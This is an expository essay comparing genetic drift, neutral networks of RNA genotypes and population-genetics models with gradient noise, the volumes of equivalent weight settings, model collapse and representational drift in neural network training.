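In 2005 Robert Brandon defined drift as "any deviation from the expected levels of reproduction due to sampling error", which combines process and outcome. Gradient noise is sampling error, but a training run has no levels of reproduction, because each weight setting has exactly one successor. Brandon also holds that selection and drift are a single process of sampling. This does suit SGD, because drawing one batch produces both the useful part of the step and the noise. Ciprian Jeler suggested in 2024 that Brandon and Millstein are both right, because there could be two kinds of drift, one that is a separate process from selection and one that is not. If gradient noise resembles either kind, it is the second.

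A better biological match may be selection in a changing environment. Each batch has its own loss gradient, and the weights respond to successive batches as a population might respond to a dry year followed by a wet one. Sewall Wright once counted such fluctuations in selection as a type of drift. The biologists Cain and Currey objected in 1963 that this lumped together processes with different biological significance, and they proposed the name "sampling drift" for the accidents of reproduction alone. Wright adopted the term in 1978. Millstein also distinguishes the two processes, even though they can cause similar changes in frequency. The comparison with changing environments also explains why it no longer matters which batch comes next once a network fits every example exactly. The weather would likewise stop changing a population that was perfectly adapted to both wet and dry years.

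### Training by mutation

The strongest evidence for the analogy comes from results that derive gradient descent from an evolutionary process. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2021) analyses a way of training a network without computing gradients. At each step, the method adds a small random number to every weight. It keeps this "mutation" if the loss does not rise. If the loss rises by Δ, it keeps the mutation with probability e^(−βΔ) and otherwise returns to the old weights. The method accepts many harmful mutations when β is small and almost none when β is large.

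Most mutations that pass this test lower the loss, so on average the weights follow the gradient. Whitelam and colleagues proved that if the mutations are very small, with variance σ², the weights move as they would under gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus white noise, meaning independent random pushes that are equally strong in every direction and at every weight setting. If the method accepts only changes that do not raise the loss, it becomes a form of gradient descent whose speed does not depend on the steepness of the slope.

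They tested this version on a network with 90 weights and biases that learned a sine curve. Individual runs fluctuated around the path of ordinary gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely, apart from some discrepancy in the largest weights. But averaging removes the random differences between runs that a theory of drift is meant to explain.

The noise in a single run is more informative. Suppose the two-weight network trains by mutation with a finite β and reaches the curve uv = 1. The method accepts any small change along the curve and some changes that raise the loss slightly, so the network keeps drifting among equally good solutions. Training by mutation is equivalent to gradient descent plus white noise, but the noise in SGD comes from batches and vanishes at an exact fit, so under SGD the network would stop.

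Whitelam and colleagues stress that their method needs only one copy of the network, not a population. This helps the analogy because training also uses one copy, but it means the random wandering comes from mutation rather than from the sampling of parents.

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, connected SGD with a model from population genetics. Their algorithm tries N random changes to the weights, measures the loss after each one separately, and keeps the best. They proved that, for a given batch, the best change approaches the SGD step as N grows without limit, provided that the steps are very small, the loss is smooth and the gradient is not zero.

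The biological model behind the algorithm assumes that selection is strong (Ns much greater than 1) and that mutations are rare (Nμ below 1), so that each mutation either spreads through the population or disappears before the next one arrives. Drift then has little effect on the outcome, because mutations under such strong selection are not effectively neutral. The theorem also requires a non-zero gradient, which excludes every point in an equal-loss set of minima. The theorem therefore supports comparing SGD with selection while the loss is still falling, but not comparing gradient noise with drift.

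When the population size N is finite, the best of the random changes will differ from the true gradient by chance, and Kucharavy and colleagues suggest that this effect acts like noise in SGD. They measured the noise in SGD using a network of about 10,000 weights that classified handwritten digits. With batches of four images, two updates from the same weights most often pointed about 80 degrees apart, while updates from batches of 1,024 pointed in nearly the same direction. Their evolutionary algorithm, trying 20 changes at a time, brought a similar network to over 60% accuracy in 800 steps.

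They also found that random changes to a fully trained network all made it worse. The network may still have had equally good neighbours, because a random change to all the weights at once will almost always include some movement off an equal-loss set. Neutral mutations are therefore hard to find by changing every weight at random, whereas a mutation in DNA often alters a single letter.

### Population size as temperature

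Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, drew a precise analogy between some models of evolution and the physics of heat. Physicists' models of noisy gradient descent have the same mathematical form, so the analogy is relevant to training. The analogy applies when mutations are so rare that nearly all members of a population have the same genotype at any time. The population then moves from one genotype to another as a unit, each time a mutation reaches fixation.

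If each copy of genotype b has an advantage s over genotype a, then by Kimura's formula a mutation from a to b is about e^((4N−2)s) times as likely to fix as a mutation from b back to a. If the two mutations are equally common, the population will spend that many times as long at b as at a in the long run. With s = 0.0001, the ratio is about 55 in a population of 10,000 but only 1.5 in a population of 1,000.

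The same reasoning extends to any number of genotypes. In the long run the probability of finding the population at a genotype with fitness F is proportional to

e^(β × log F)

where β is about twice the effective population size, as *Mount Fuji’s stubby peak* states for Wright–Fisher populations with rare, reversible mutations. Physicists know this as the Boltzmann distribution. In physics, the probability of a state with energy E at temperature T is proportional to e^(−E/T), so minus the logarithm of fitness plays the part of energy and 1/β plays the part of temperature. Small populations are "hot" and often have inferior genotypes, while large ones are "cold" and stay near the fittest.

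If some mutations are more common than others, the formula needs another factor, which *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* calls mutational entropy. *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* disputes treating population size as inverse temperature, because the two are interchangeable only while the environment stays the same.

Something similar would happen in training if gradient noise were white. Near a minimum, take one direction in which the loss rises by hx²/2 at distance x, so that h is the curvature. Each step of SGD shrinks x by a factor 1 − ηh and adds noise with variance η²c, where c is the variance of the gradient noise in that direction. For small steps, the shrinking and the noise balance when the variance of x is ηc/2h. In a Boltzmann distribution with the loss as energy, the variance would be T/h. The two agree if

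T = ηc/2

Since c is proportional to 1/B, a larger batch lowers the temperature, as a larger population does in the theory of Sella and Hirsh. This is the best argument for treating batch size as a counterpart of population size. The argument holds only if c is the same in every direction and at every weight setting, so that there is a single temperature.

Batch noise does not meet this condition. Ziyin and colleagues analysed linear regression with label noise of variance σ², using half the squared error as the loss. With small steps and fairly large batches, c is approximately σ²h/B, so the noise is strongest where the loss is most curved. The variance of x is then ησ²/(2B) in every direction, whereas a Boltzmann distribution would be narrow in the steep directions and wide in the flat ones. By the formula for T, a direction with 100 times the curvature would have 100 times the temperature.

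The temperature also changes with position. In the two-weight network with label noise, the variance of the gradient noise is about eight times as large at (4, 0.25) as at (1, 1), although the loss is the same at both points. Without label noise or a penalty, the temperature is zero everywhere on the curve. A population of constant size has the same temperature at every genotype, so it still moves between equally fit genotypes.

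Ziyin and colleagues recount that early theories of SGD assumed white noise, and that many later ones assumed a covariance proportional to the Hessian. The later assumption was an improvement because it made the noise stronger in directions of high curvature, but it still fails when the network fits the training data exactly, since the noise then disappears while the Hessian generally remains nonzero.

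### Where machine learning does sample a population

Neuroevolution is the training or design of neural networks by mutation and selection. Whitelam and colleagues studied its simplest form, but many versions keep a population of networks and choose some of them as parents of the next generation. Drift in the strict sense of Beatty, Hodge and Millstein can occur in these versions, because the networks differ in heritable ways and, when several are equally good, which of them leave copies is a matter of chance. If 20 equally good networks produce 20 offspring by random copying, a new neutral mutation in one of them has a 1 in 20 chance of eventual fixation.

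Galván (2021), in *Neuroevolution in Deep Learning*, applies Kimura's idea to neuroevolution. In his example, a list of genes encodes the layers of an image-recognition network and how they connect. Some genes describe parts that do not connect to the output, so these parts never appear in the finished network and mutations in those genes are neutral. Such mutations could save computing time, because an unchanged network does not need testing again. It is less clear whether they help the search, which Galván thinks depends on the problem, the encoding and the kinds of mutation. At the time, he knew of no work on neutrality in the neuroevolution of deep networks.

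Many of these methods use mutation without recombination, so each offspring inherits a whole network description from one parent. A useful mutation that spreads therefore carries along every neutral mutation in the same network, as if all the genes were close neighbours on one chromosome.

Training models on the output of earlier models matches the Wright–Fisher model much more closely. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) analyses a very simple language model that stores only the frequency of each word. The model generates M words by drawing each one at random according to these frequencies, a new model takes its frequencies from that text, and the cycle repeats. If the new text replaces all of the old, this is exactly Wright–Fisher sampling, with words in place of gene copies. A word that does not appear in the new text is lost permanently. A word with a frequency of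 1 in 10,000 has about a 37% chance of being absent from a text of 10,000 words, which is the same risk of loss that a new mutation faces in its first generation.

Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, describes the same process for any list of items a model might know or do. When each model learns from n samples of its parent's output, the average diversity of the items falls by 1/n of its value each generation. With 200 samples, it halves in about 138 generations.

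Each generation has only one model, but drift can still occur because the population in this theory is the sample of output, as Gilestro points out, and each item in the sample is an individual. The frequencies of words or facts drift, and therefore so does the function that the model computes. The theory does not explain why a network has one set of weights rather than another that computes the same function. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) comes closer by describing the parameters of successive models as a random walk, but its randomness also comes from the data passed between models, not from the batches within one run.

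Real networks do not copy frequencies exactly. Gilestro found that two types of sequence model gave some probability to items they had never seen, and so lost diversity more slowly than the Wright–Fisher model predicts. An image generator had the opposite bias, concentrating on its most common outputs, and went from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) adds that image models have so many possible outputs, varying almost continuously, that none is ever truly lost. It therefore recommends continuous versions of the Wright–Fisher model for images and the original for words.

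Selection also enters this process when people or programs choose which generated texts to publish. Riis shows that rules that reward quality, correctness or novelty can preserve structure in the text that the simple models would otherwise lose, whereas publishing whatever the models typically produce does not.

Without selection or new data, the counterpart of fixation is a model that always gives the same output. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) simulated chains of models to see when this collapse happens. Training each model on the output of several recent predecessors only delayed it. When the training data came from a pool of real data and the output of all earlier models, only one run in 100 collapsed within 500 generations.

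Gilestro compares fresh real data to immigration, which keeps a small population from losing all its variety. If each generation adds m real samples to a much larger number of generated ones, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its level in the real data. One real sample per generation preserves two thirds of the diversity and ten preserve 95%, however large the generated sample is. This measure mostly reflects common items, and preserving rare ones takes far more real data. An item with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 has only a 63% chance of appearing among 10,000 real samples, and even then the next round of sampling may lose it.

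## Neutral networks of genotypes and sets of weights that compute the same function

A population can move far from its starting genotype without losing fitness only if each neutral mutation leaves another within reach. Biologists have studied the arrangement of equally fit genotypes most thoroughly in RNA, because computers can quickly predict the shape a short RNA molecule folds into. Many weight settings of a neural network also compute the same function, and researchers have borrowed ideas from the RNA work to study how large the set of settings for a given function is and how likely training is to reach it.

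### Many RNA sequences with one shape

An RNA molecule is a chain of units called nucleotides, which come in four types, G, C, A and U. G can pair with C, A with U and, more weakly, G with U. These pairs fold the chain into a pattern of stems and loops called its secondary structure. This shape largely determines what the molecule can do, so biologists often treat it as the phenotype and the nucleotide sequence as the genotype. A mutation then counts as neutral if it leaves the shape unchanged. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* notes that this is a simpler notion than Kimura's, which depends on fitness.

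A chain of L letters has 4^L possible sequences, and each sequence has 3L neighbours that differ from it in one letter. *Neutral networks of genotypes* (Manrubia and Cuesta, 2010) gives a figure of about 10²⁸ sequences compatible with the shape of a transfer RNA, a 76-letter molecule that cells use to make proteins. Sequences with the same shape can differ in every letter. In a sample of 35-letter sequences that all folded the same way, two sequences differed on average in 10 to 15 letters.

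Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, worked through all 1.1 trillion sequences of 20 letters and found that they fold into only 11,219 shapes. That averages about 98 million sequences per shape, but the distribution is very uneven. For sequences of 35 letters, Manrubia and Cuesta describe about a thousand common shapes, each about a thousand times as frequent as any of the millions of rare ones. This unevenness is called phenotype bias, and *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* also finds it in models of protein folding and self-assembling tiles.

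A simple model explains how single-letter changes can connect a large set of sequences with the same shape. Suppose shapes were assigned to sequences at random, and a fraction p of sequences had the shape of interest. After a step from one such sequence to a neighbour with the same shape, there are 3L − 1 new neighbours to try, and on average (3L − 1)p of them have the right shape. If this number is greater than 1, the walk can usually continue, and a large part of the set is connected. For sequences of 100 letters, p only has to exceed about 0.3%.

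Real RNA is better connected than this model predicts. Schaper and Louis describe a connected group of about 460 million sequences that all fold into the third most common shape for 20-letter sequences. If these were scattered at random among the 1.1 trillion possible sequences, only about one in 40 would be one letter away from another member of the group. The group is connected because sequences that differ by one letter tend to fold alike. Many letters in the loops have no partner, so changing one of them often leaves every pair intact.

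However, the sequences for one shape usually fall into several large groups rather than one, partly because of the pairing rules. Single changes can turn a G–C pair into G–U and then A–U, and the two letters can still pair after each change. Turning G–C into C–G requires changing both letters, and after the first change they no longer pair. Two sequences can therefore have the same shape but belong to separate neutral networks. The two-weight network had a similar gap, since (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function but lie on different branches of the curve uv = 1.

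### How a population crosses a neutral network

When mutations are rare, a population moves through the neutral network as a unit, one step each time a neutral mutation drifts to fixation. If L is the number of letters in the molecule, μ is the mutation rate per letter and ρ is the fraction of mutations that keep the shape, Kimura's argument gives Lμρ steps per generation, regardless of population size. A 100-letter molecule with a mutation rate of one in a million, half of whose mutations are neutral, would take a step about every 20,000 generations. When mutations are common, the population spreads over many sequences and tends to gather around those with more neighbours that keep the shape. In both cases purifying selection removes mutants that lose a necessary shape, so most of the letters can change over time while the population keeps a working molecule.

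Manrubia and Cuesta describe an experiment by Erik Schultes and David Bartel with two ribozymes, which are RNA molecules that speed up chemical reactions. One joins RNA strands, and the other, from the hepatitis delta virus, cuts itself. Their sequences were no more alike than chance would predict. After about 40 changes, the researchers found two sequences only two letters apart, one that could still join RNA and one that could still cut itself, without a major loss of performance. The two ribozymes' neutral networks therefore nearly meet. The experiment shows that a path between the ribozymes exists, but not how long a population would need to find it.

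Movement through a neutral network also changes which new shapes one mutation can produce. A 20-letter sequence has 60 neighbours, so one mutation can turn it into at most 60 other shapes. The connected group of 460 million sequences has neighbours with 8,638 other shapes, about three quarters of the total. Manrubia and Cuesta think this may explain why some species in the fossil record appear to stay the same for long periods and then change suddenly. They see the same pattern in influenza A, where changes that make little difference to the virus build up until, every 2 to 8 years, a variant escapes human immunity and quickly replaces the others.

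### The neutral space of a function

In *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) took the term "neutral space" from this literature. They describe a neural network as a map from weight settings to functions, much as RNA folding maps sequences to shapes. The neutral space of a function is the set of all weight settings that compute it.

The size of this set depends on what counts as the same function. If two settings must give the same output for every input, the neutral space in the two-weight example is the curve uv = 1. A curve has no area, so weights drawn at random have zero probability of landing on it. Zhang and colleagues study classifiers, and treat two settings as the same function if they assign the same labels to a chosen list of inputs. Small changes to the weights usually leave these labels unchanged, so this kind of neutral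 space has volume.

The loss can vary within such a region. Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which depends on how confident each answer is as well as whether it is correct, so two sets of weights can label every image identically and still have different losses. In these experiments, "neutral" therefore means that the labels stay the same, even if the loss changes.

### Symmetries and free dimensions

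Some weight settings compute the same function whatever the training data are, such as those that differ only in the order of the neurons within a hidden layer. Reordering a layer of n neurons generally gives n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 equivalent settings, which is 6 for three neurons and about 8 × 10⁴⁷ for 40. These settings are separate points in weight space. Other operations, such as rescaling ReLU neurons, change the weights continuously without changing the function, and rescaling gives one dimension of freedom for each hidden neuron.

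The training data leave much more freedom, as Cooper's theorem showed. In a network with D weights and one output that fits n training examples, a small change to the weights leaves the output for an example unchanged, to a first approximation, if the change is at right angles to the gradient of that output. Each example therefore imposes one equation on the change, and if the n equations are independent, D − n dimensions remain free. The equations are independent when the table of gradients, with one row per example and one column per weight, has rank n, which means that no row is a combination of the others.

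The two-weight network shows why the condition matters. With the two examples x = 1 and x = 2, D − n is 0, yet every point on the curve uv = 1 still fits both examples. The gradients of the outputs are (v, u) and (2v, 2u). The second is twice the first, so the second example adds no constraint.

Zhang and colleagues trained a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons each and one output, for a total of 33,081 weights and biases. It learned to sort 500 images of handwritten digits into two classes. Keeping its outputs for those 500 images fixed constrains at most 500 dimensions, so at least 32,581 remain free. Rescaling the 80 hidden neurons accounts for only 80 of these. Moving along most of the others would leave the outputs for the training images unchanged but change the output for some other image.

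### Paths between equivalent settings

A straight line between two sets of weights that compute the same function often passes through sets that perform badly. Take a network with two ReLU neurons that computes the absolute value of x, with one neuron active for positive inputs and the other for negative inputs. Their incoming weights are 1 and −1, and both outgoing weights are 1. Swapping the neurons changes the incoming weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the function the same. Halfway between the two sets, both incoming weights are 0, so the network outputs 0 for every input. Putting the neurons in the same order first avoids this problem, because the two sets are then identical. For the same reason, anyone who averages the weights of two separately trained networks, or compares them neuron by neuron, has to match up the neurons first.

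A spare neuron makes it possible to go from one order to the other without any change in the function. Call the working neurons A and B, and let the spare neuron S have an outgoing weight of 0. The path has these steps:

1. Change S's incoming weights until they equal A's. The output does not change, because S's outgoing weight is 0.
2. Lower A's outgoing weight to 0 while raising S's by the same amount. The two neurons have the same activity, so the output stays the same.
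3. A is now spare. Give it B's incoming weights and move B's outgoing weight to it in the same way.
4. B is now spare. Give it S's incoming weights and move S's outgoing weight to it.

A and B have now exchanged roles, and S is spare again. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* showed that one extra neuron per layer can join separate solutions into a connected set in this way.

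The extra neuron gives the trained network a way around a gap, as a longer series of neutral mutations does for RNA. Gradient descent without noise would not take this path, however, because the loss is flat all along it.

### The arrival of the frequent

The number of sequences that fold into a shape affects how soon a population evolves it. Schaper and Louis considered a population that already has one shape, q, and might gain another, p, by mutation. Let φ be the probability that a random mutation turns q into p, averaged over all sequences that fold into q. For RNA, φ is roughly proportional to the share of all sequences that fold into p, although for some pairs of shapes φ is zero even when p is common.

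A population of N molecules has about NLμ mutations per generation, and on average a fraction φ of them produce p. If the population is spread widely over the sequences for q, the probability that p has not yet appeared after T generations is e^(−NLμφT). This falls to one half when

T = ln 2/(NLμφ)

so a shape that is a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as long to appear. When mutations are so rare that the population explores by drift, a different formula applies, in which N cancels out if the population is large compared with the length of the molecule. The waiting time is still proportional to 1/φ.

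Schaper and Louis simulated 100 molecules of 20 letters, starting from the third most common shape. The most frequent alternative shapes appeared within about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, more than 42% of the shapes within one mutation of the starting set had not appeared, and finding them all would have taken an estimated 10¹³ generations or more.

They then made two fitter shapes available to the population. The molecules had 12 letters, and 6.7% of mutations from the starting shape led to a frequent new shape while 0.15% led to a rare one. The frequent shape had a fitness advantage of 0.002. In a population of 1,000, it usually reached fixation first, even when the rare shape was much fitter. According to Kimura's formula, adapted to organisms with a single copy of each gene, the rare shape needs about 50 times the frequent shape's advantage to have an even chance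 of reaching fixation first if mutations come one at a time. The simulations favoured the frequent shape even more than this kind of calculation predicts, because a population that stays at one sequence for a long time keeps producing the same mutants.

Schaper and Louis call this effect the arrival of the frequent. The fitter shape loses because it has not yet appeared when the more frequent one spreads. A phenotype with many genotypes also has an advantage in the long-run equilibrium of Sella and Hirsh, because the population can have any of those genotypes, but the arrival of the frequent does not require an equilibrium.

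Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues (2021), in *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, tested the idea on natural RNA. They took known sequences of six lengths from a public database, predicted their shapes and grouped similar ones. The natural sequences of 126 letters had only 68 of about 10¹² possible shapes. They then predicted the shapes of one to five million random sequences of each length. The random sequences produced 224 of the 225 natural shapes, and shapes that came up more often at random tended to be more common in the database, with correlations from 0.86 to 0.95.

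This agreement is surprising because the random sequences had not undergone selection, and most biologists think that RNA shapes matter for survival. Dingle and colleagues suggest that selection keeps the first shape that is good enough and then improves other parts of the sequence. Their conclusion depends on the database being representative of nature. They found one clear exception in transfer RNA, which is overrepresented because researchers have studied it so much. But they argue that the close match would be hard to explain if such biases were common.

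### The probability of a function

In neural networks, the probability P(f) that random weights compute the function f corresponds to the share of sequences that fold into a given shape. Researchers usually draw these weights from the distribution that sets the starting weights for training, so P(f) measures the volume of f's neutral space, with likely starting weights counting for more.

A single neuron with two weights, a and b, shows how uneven P(f) can be. Suppose it answers "yes" to an input x when ax + b is positive, and a and b are drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. For the inputs 1 and 2, the neuron can compute four functions. "Yes to both" and "no to both" each have a probability of about 45%, while the two functions that treat the inputs differently have about 5% each. If the training data consist of the input 1 with the answer "yes", the functions that fit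 are "yes to both" and "yes to 1 only", so about 90% of the random settings that fit the data also answer "yes" to 2. This share is the Bayesian posterior probability of "yes to both", which is its P(f) divided by the total P(f) of all functions that fit.

Zhang and colleagues measured P(f) for a larger network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and a yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They drew 100 million random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions had been equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would have been about 10⁻²³, but some appeared often enough for the researchers to estimate their probabilities. The most probable of those they examined were the constant functions, which give the same answer to every combination. Most of the other common functions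 gave the same answer to nearly all combinations.

They also trained the network with SGD and looked at the 1,000 functions it reached most often. Functions with a higher P(f) tended to have flatter minima, as one would expect if a large region has more room around a typical point. But this experiment does not establish how the frequency with which SGD reaches each function compares with P(f).

### Whether SGD follows the volumes

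Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made that comparison. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell even from odd handwritten digits. They repeated the training a million times on the same 10,000 images, starting each run from new random weights and stopping it when the network classified all the images correctly. They then recorded how each trained network labelled 100 further images, and treated each of the roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible lists of labels as a different function.

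They estimated the Bayesian probabilities by drawing a million functions from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that exactly matches a random network with infinitely wide layers. Searching for random weights that happened to fit would have taken far too long.

The two sets of samples agreed closely. They had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the samples from the Gaussian process. A few dozen functions made up 90% of the probability in both cases, and the two probabilities for a function usually differed by less than a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other training algorithms, types of network and data, including film reviews and photographs of clothes. They concluded that the bias towards functions that do well on new data is mostly present before training begins, in the volumes of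 the neutral spaces.

Many researchers instead credit SGD itself, especially the noise from small batches, which they believe leads to flatter minima. Mingard and colleagues accept that the choice of algorithm matters, but think its effect is smaller. In the main experiment, SGD made errors on 1.88% of the new images and the Gaussian process on 1.61%. Changing the batch size made some difference, but changing the step size could offset it. According to Zhang and colleagues, volume may explain why networks with more weights than examples do well on new data at all, while the details of training explain improvements of a few percentage points, which can matter a lot in practice.

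There is reason for caution about the agreement because the Gaussian process only approximates a real network. Mingard and colleagues mention that Wenzel and others found larger differences in 2020 when they sampled finite-width networks more directly. The comparison also covers only functions that appear often enough to be counted. Mingard and colleagues could estimate the Bayesian probability of much worse functions, but could only conjecture that SGD avoids them to the same degree.

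The number of matching functions may also overstate the evidence. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so the probability of a whole list of labels was close to the product of the probabilities for each image. If so, SGD and the Gaussian process would agree on hundreds of functions as long as they agreed on how difficult each of 100 images is. That would still be a notable result, but it would amount to about a hundred matching numbers rather than many hundreds.

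The match is not mathematically guaranteed either. Suppose that gradient descent trains the single neuron to output "yes" on the input 1, and stops as soon as it does. Half of the random starts already output "yes" on 1, and about 90% of those also output "yes" on 2. In the other half, training raises a and b by equal amounts until a + b is just above zero. At that point 2a + b is almost equal to a, which is as likely to be positive as negative, so only half of these runs output "yes" on 2. Overall, about 70% of runs output "yes" on 2, compared with 90% of random weights that fit. With longer training, the share rises towards 100%. Most runs end in the larger region in every case, but the size of the majority depends on when training stops.

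### A bias that does not need drift

The explanation from volume predicts that, of two functions that fit the training data equally well, the one that occupies far more of weight space should turn up far more often. Kimura's theory makes no such prediction, because drift gives equally fit variants at equal frequencies the same chance of fixation.

In RNA, drift may help a population find new shapes, but frequent shapes also appear first in large, varied populations that don't need drift to find them. In training, the bias can arise without any noise. The single neuron had one training example, so every batch gave the full gradient and only the starting weights were random. For real networks, Mingard and colleagues describe how often training produces a function as a measure of the size of its basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training ends at that function. A function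 with a large neutral space tends to have a large basin.

They also compared SGD with the neural tangent kernel, a theory that approximates gradient descent in infinitely wide networks with infinitely small steps, and so has no gradient noise. Every function that the theory produced also appeared among the SGD runs, and these functions accounted for about 66% of the runs. Gradient noise need not explain the remaining third, because the theory also differs from SGD in width and step size, and Mingard and colleagues suspect the step size.

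The size of the basins is the most plausible explanation for the agreement with Bayesian probabilities that Mingard and colleagues found. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would sample weight settings with these probabilities if its noise were white and had the right temperature. Batch noise is not white, so it doesn't explain the agreement.

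Dingle and colleagues themselves draw the comparison with trained networks, and they call their explanation of RNA shapes nonadaptive. Their explanation relies on a bias in which variants arise, whereas Kimura's relies on chance in which variants spread, so the two are nonadaptive in different senses. The shared mathematics also makes the comparison with training look closer than it is. An evolving population finds new shapes among sequences close to those it already has, while a training run usually starts from random weights and follows the slope of the loss to a function that fits the data.

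### Which point in a neutral space

P(f) is the total probability of a whole neutral space, so it can't explain why a run ends at one setting of the weights in that space rather than another. The starting weights of all neurons in a layer are usually drawn from the same distribution, and SGD applies the same update rule to each neuron. By symmetry, each of the n! orders of the layer's n neurons is then equally likely, and the random seed determines which one a run ends with.

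Training is not equally likely to reach every position in a neutral space. In the two-weight network, small starting weights lead to positions near (1, 1), while reaching (4, 0.25) requires starting weights that are large and lopsided. The position matters to anyone studying a network's internal workings, because two sets of weights that compute the same function can produce very different hidden activity.

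The training algorithm also affects the position. Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of network with plain SGD and with two variants, Adam and Entropy-SGD. All three reached functions with similar P(f) and similar accuracy on new images, but the flatness of the minima differed considerably.

In another experiment, they moved a network within its neutral space by rescaling its weights. The network classified all 500 digit images correctly after 140 passes through the data, and they kept training it. After 639 passes, they multiplied the weights of one layer by 5.9 and divided those of the next by 5.9, which left the function and the loss the same but made the minimum much sharper. When SGD resumed, the function changed briefly, then returned to almost what it had been, and the sharpness fell quickly. The cross-entropy loss still had a slope, which the rescaling had made steeper, so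 SGD was following that slope rather than drifting among settings of equal loss.

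## What noise does along a set of equal loss

Once SGD reaches a point where the loss has no slope, only noise can move the weights along the set of equal loss. Genetic drift has no preferred direction among equally fit variants. The same is true of gradient noise in some networks, but in others it moves the weights steadily towards one part of the set.

### A random walk at constant loss

Neuroscientists have found that the brain's response to a stimulus can change over days or weeks while behaviour stays the same. They call this representational drift. The term covers any gradual change and, unlike genetic drift, does not imply sampling in a population. In 2021 Schoonover and colleagues observed this drift in the piriform cortex, a brain region that processes smells, where responses to familiar smells changed more slowly than responses to unfamiliar ones.

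Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, asked whether gradient noise alone could produce such changes. Their network multiplies the input x by a matrix of weights U to get the hidden activity, and multiplies that by a second matrix W to get the output. It has no nonlinear function, its hidden layer is at least as large as its input, and its task is to reproduce x. The loss for one input is

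½|x − WUx|² + (γ/2) × (sum of all squared weights)

where γ sets the strength of the weight penalty. Training continues indefinitely, with one new random input at each step.

Without the penalty, multiplying U by any invertible matrix and W by its inverse would leave the output unchanged, just as doubling u and halving v does in the two-weight network. The penalty rules out most of these changes because they alter the size of the weights. It still allows rotations, which change neither the output nor the size of the weights. A rotation turns the hidden activity for all inputs together, like a rigid object. The best weight settings differ only by such rotations.

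The penalty also keeps the noise from vanishing, as it does in the two-weight network, because it makes the outputs slightly too small. If the inputs have variance 1 and γ is 0.04, for example, the best network outputs 0.96x for an input x. Each input pushes the weights towards a larger output in its own direction, while the penalty shrinks all the weights. These effects cancel only on average over the inputs, so on the equal-loss set the gradient for a single input is proportional to γ.

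This noise does not push the weights along the set. It pushes them off it, and the average gradient pulls them back. While the weights are off the set, however, the gradient for the next input has a small part that points along it. For inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, the typical distance from the set is proportional to γ√η, and the part of the gradient along the set is proportional to γ times that distance. One step therefore moves the weights along the set by an amount proportional to η × γ × γ√η, in a random direction. The squares of independent random steps add up, so the mean squared distance along the set grows at a rate proportional to

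η³γ⁴

Halving the step size makes the walk 8 times slower, and halving the penalty makes it 16 times slower. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov started more than 10,000 copies of the network from the same weights, trained them on different random inputs, and found that the copies spread apart at the rate the theory predicts.

The walk can be extremely slow. With three input dimensions and a step size η and penalty γ of 0.1 each, the paper's formula implies that the hidden activity for one input would take about 7 million steps to turn by one radian (57 degrees). With ten input dimensions, a step size of 0.005 and a penalty of 0.04, it would take about 220 billion steps.

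A network's representation of a frequent input moves more slowly than its representations of other inputs. Suppose one fixed input appears with probability α and the others are random. For small α, the theory gives rates proportional to 1 + 1.75α for the fixed input and 1 + 3α for the others. When the fixed input makes up half of all inputs, its representation moves at about 46% of the others' rate, provided the network has many input dimensions and a weak penalty. This slower movement agrees with the experiments on familiar smells. Chance therefore affects some of a network's representations more than others, even when the loss favours none of them.

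Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, found another source of movement in inputs that a network learns to ignore. One of the networks he studied uses Oja's rule, a learning rule from neuroscience that makes the network represent the directions in which its inputs vary most and suppress the others. After training, an input that lies entirely within the represented directions does not change the weights, and neither does one that lies entirely within the suppressed ones. An input with parts in both does. If the represented directions have variance 1 and k suppressed directions each have a smaller variance λ, the rate of the random walk is proportional to

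kλ²/(1 − λ)

Increasing the number of suppressed directions from 20 to 50 makes the walk 2.5 times as fast, and doubling their variance from 0.1 to 0.2 makes it 4.5 times as fast.

The same effect occurred under SGD in a network trained to reproduce its input through a hidden layer too small to hold all of it. The noise persists in this network without a weight penalty, because the network always fails to reproduce the part of the input that the hidden layer cannot hold. If the input does not vary at all along the directions the network ignores, the random walk stops.

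These random walks are the closest match to genetic drift found so far in ordinary training. Copies of a network that start out identical diverge, and the theory predicts how fast they do so but not where any of them will go. Unlike a population's variants, none of the settings ever reaches fixation, so a network can keep moving randomly for as long as training continues. Pashakhanloo also limits his theory to a late phase of training, after any directed movement along the set has ended. That directed movement can be large in networks whose best settings are not all alike.

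### Label noise pushes towards flatter solutions

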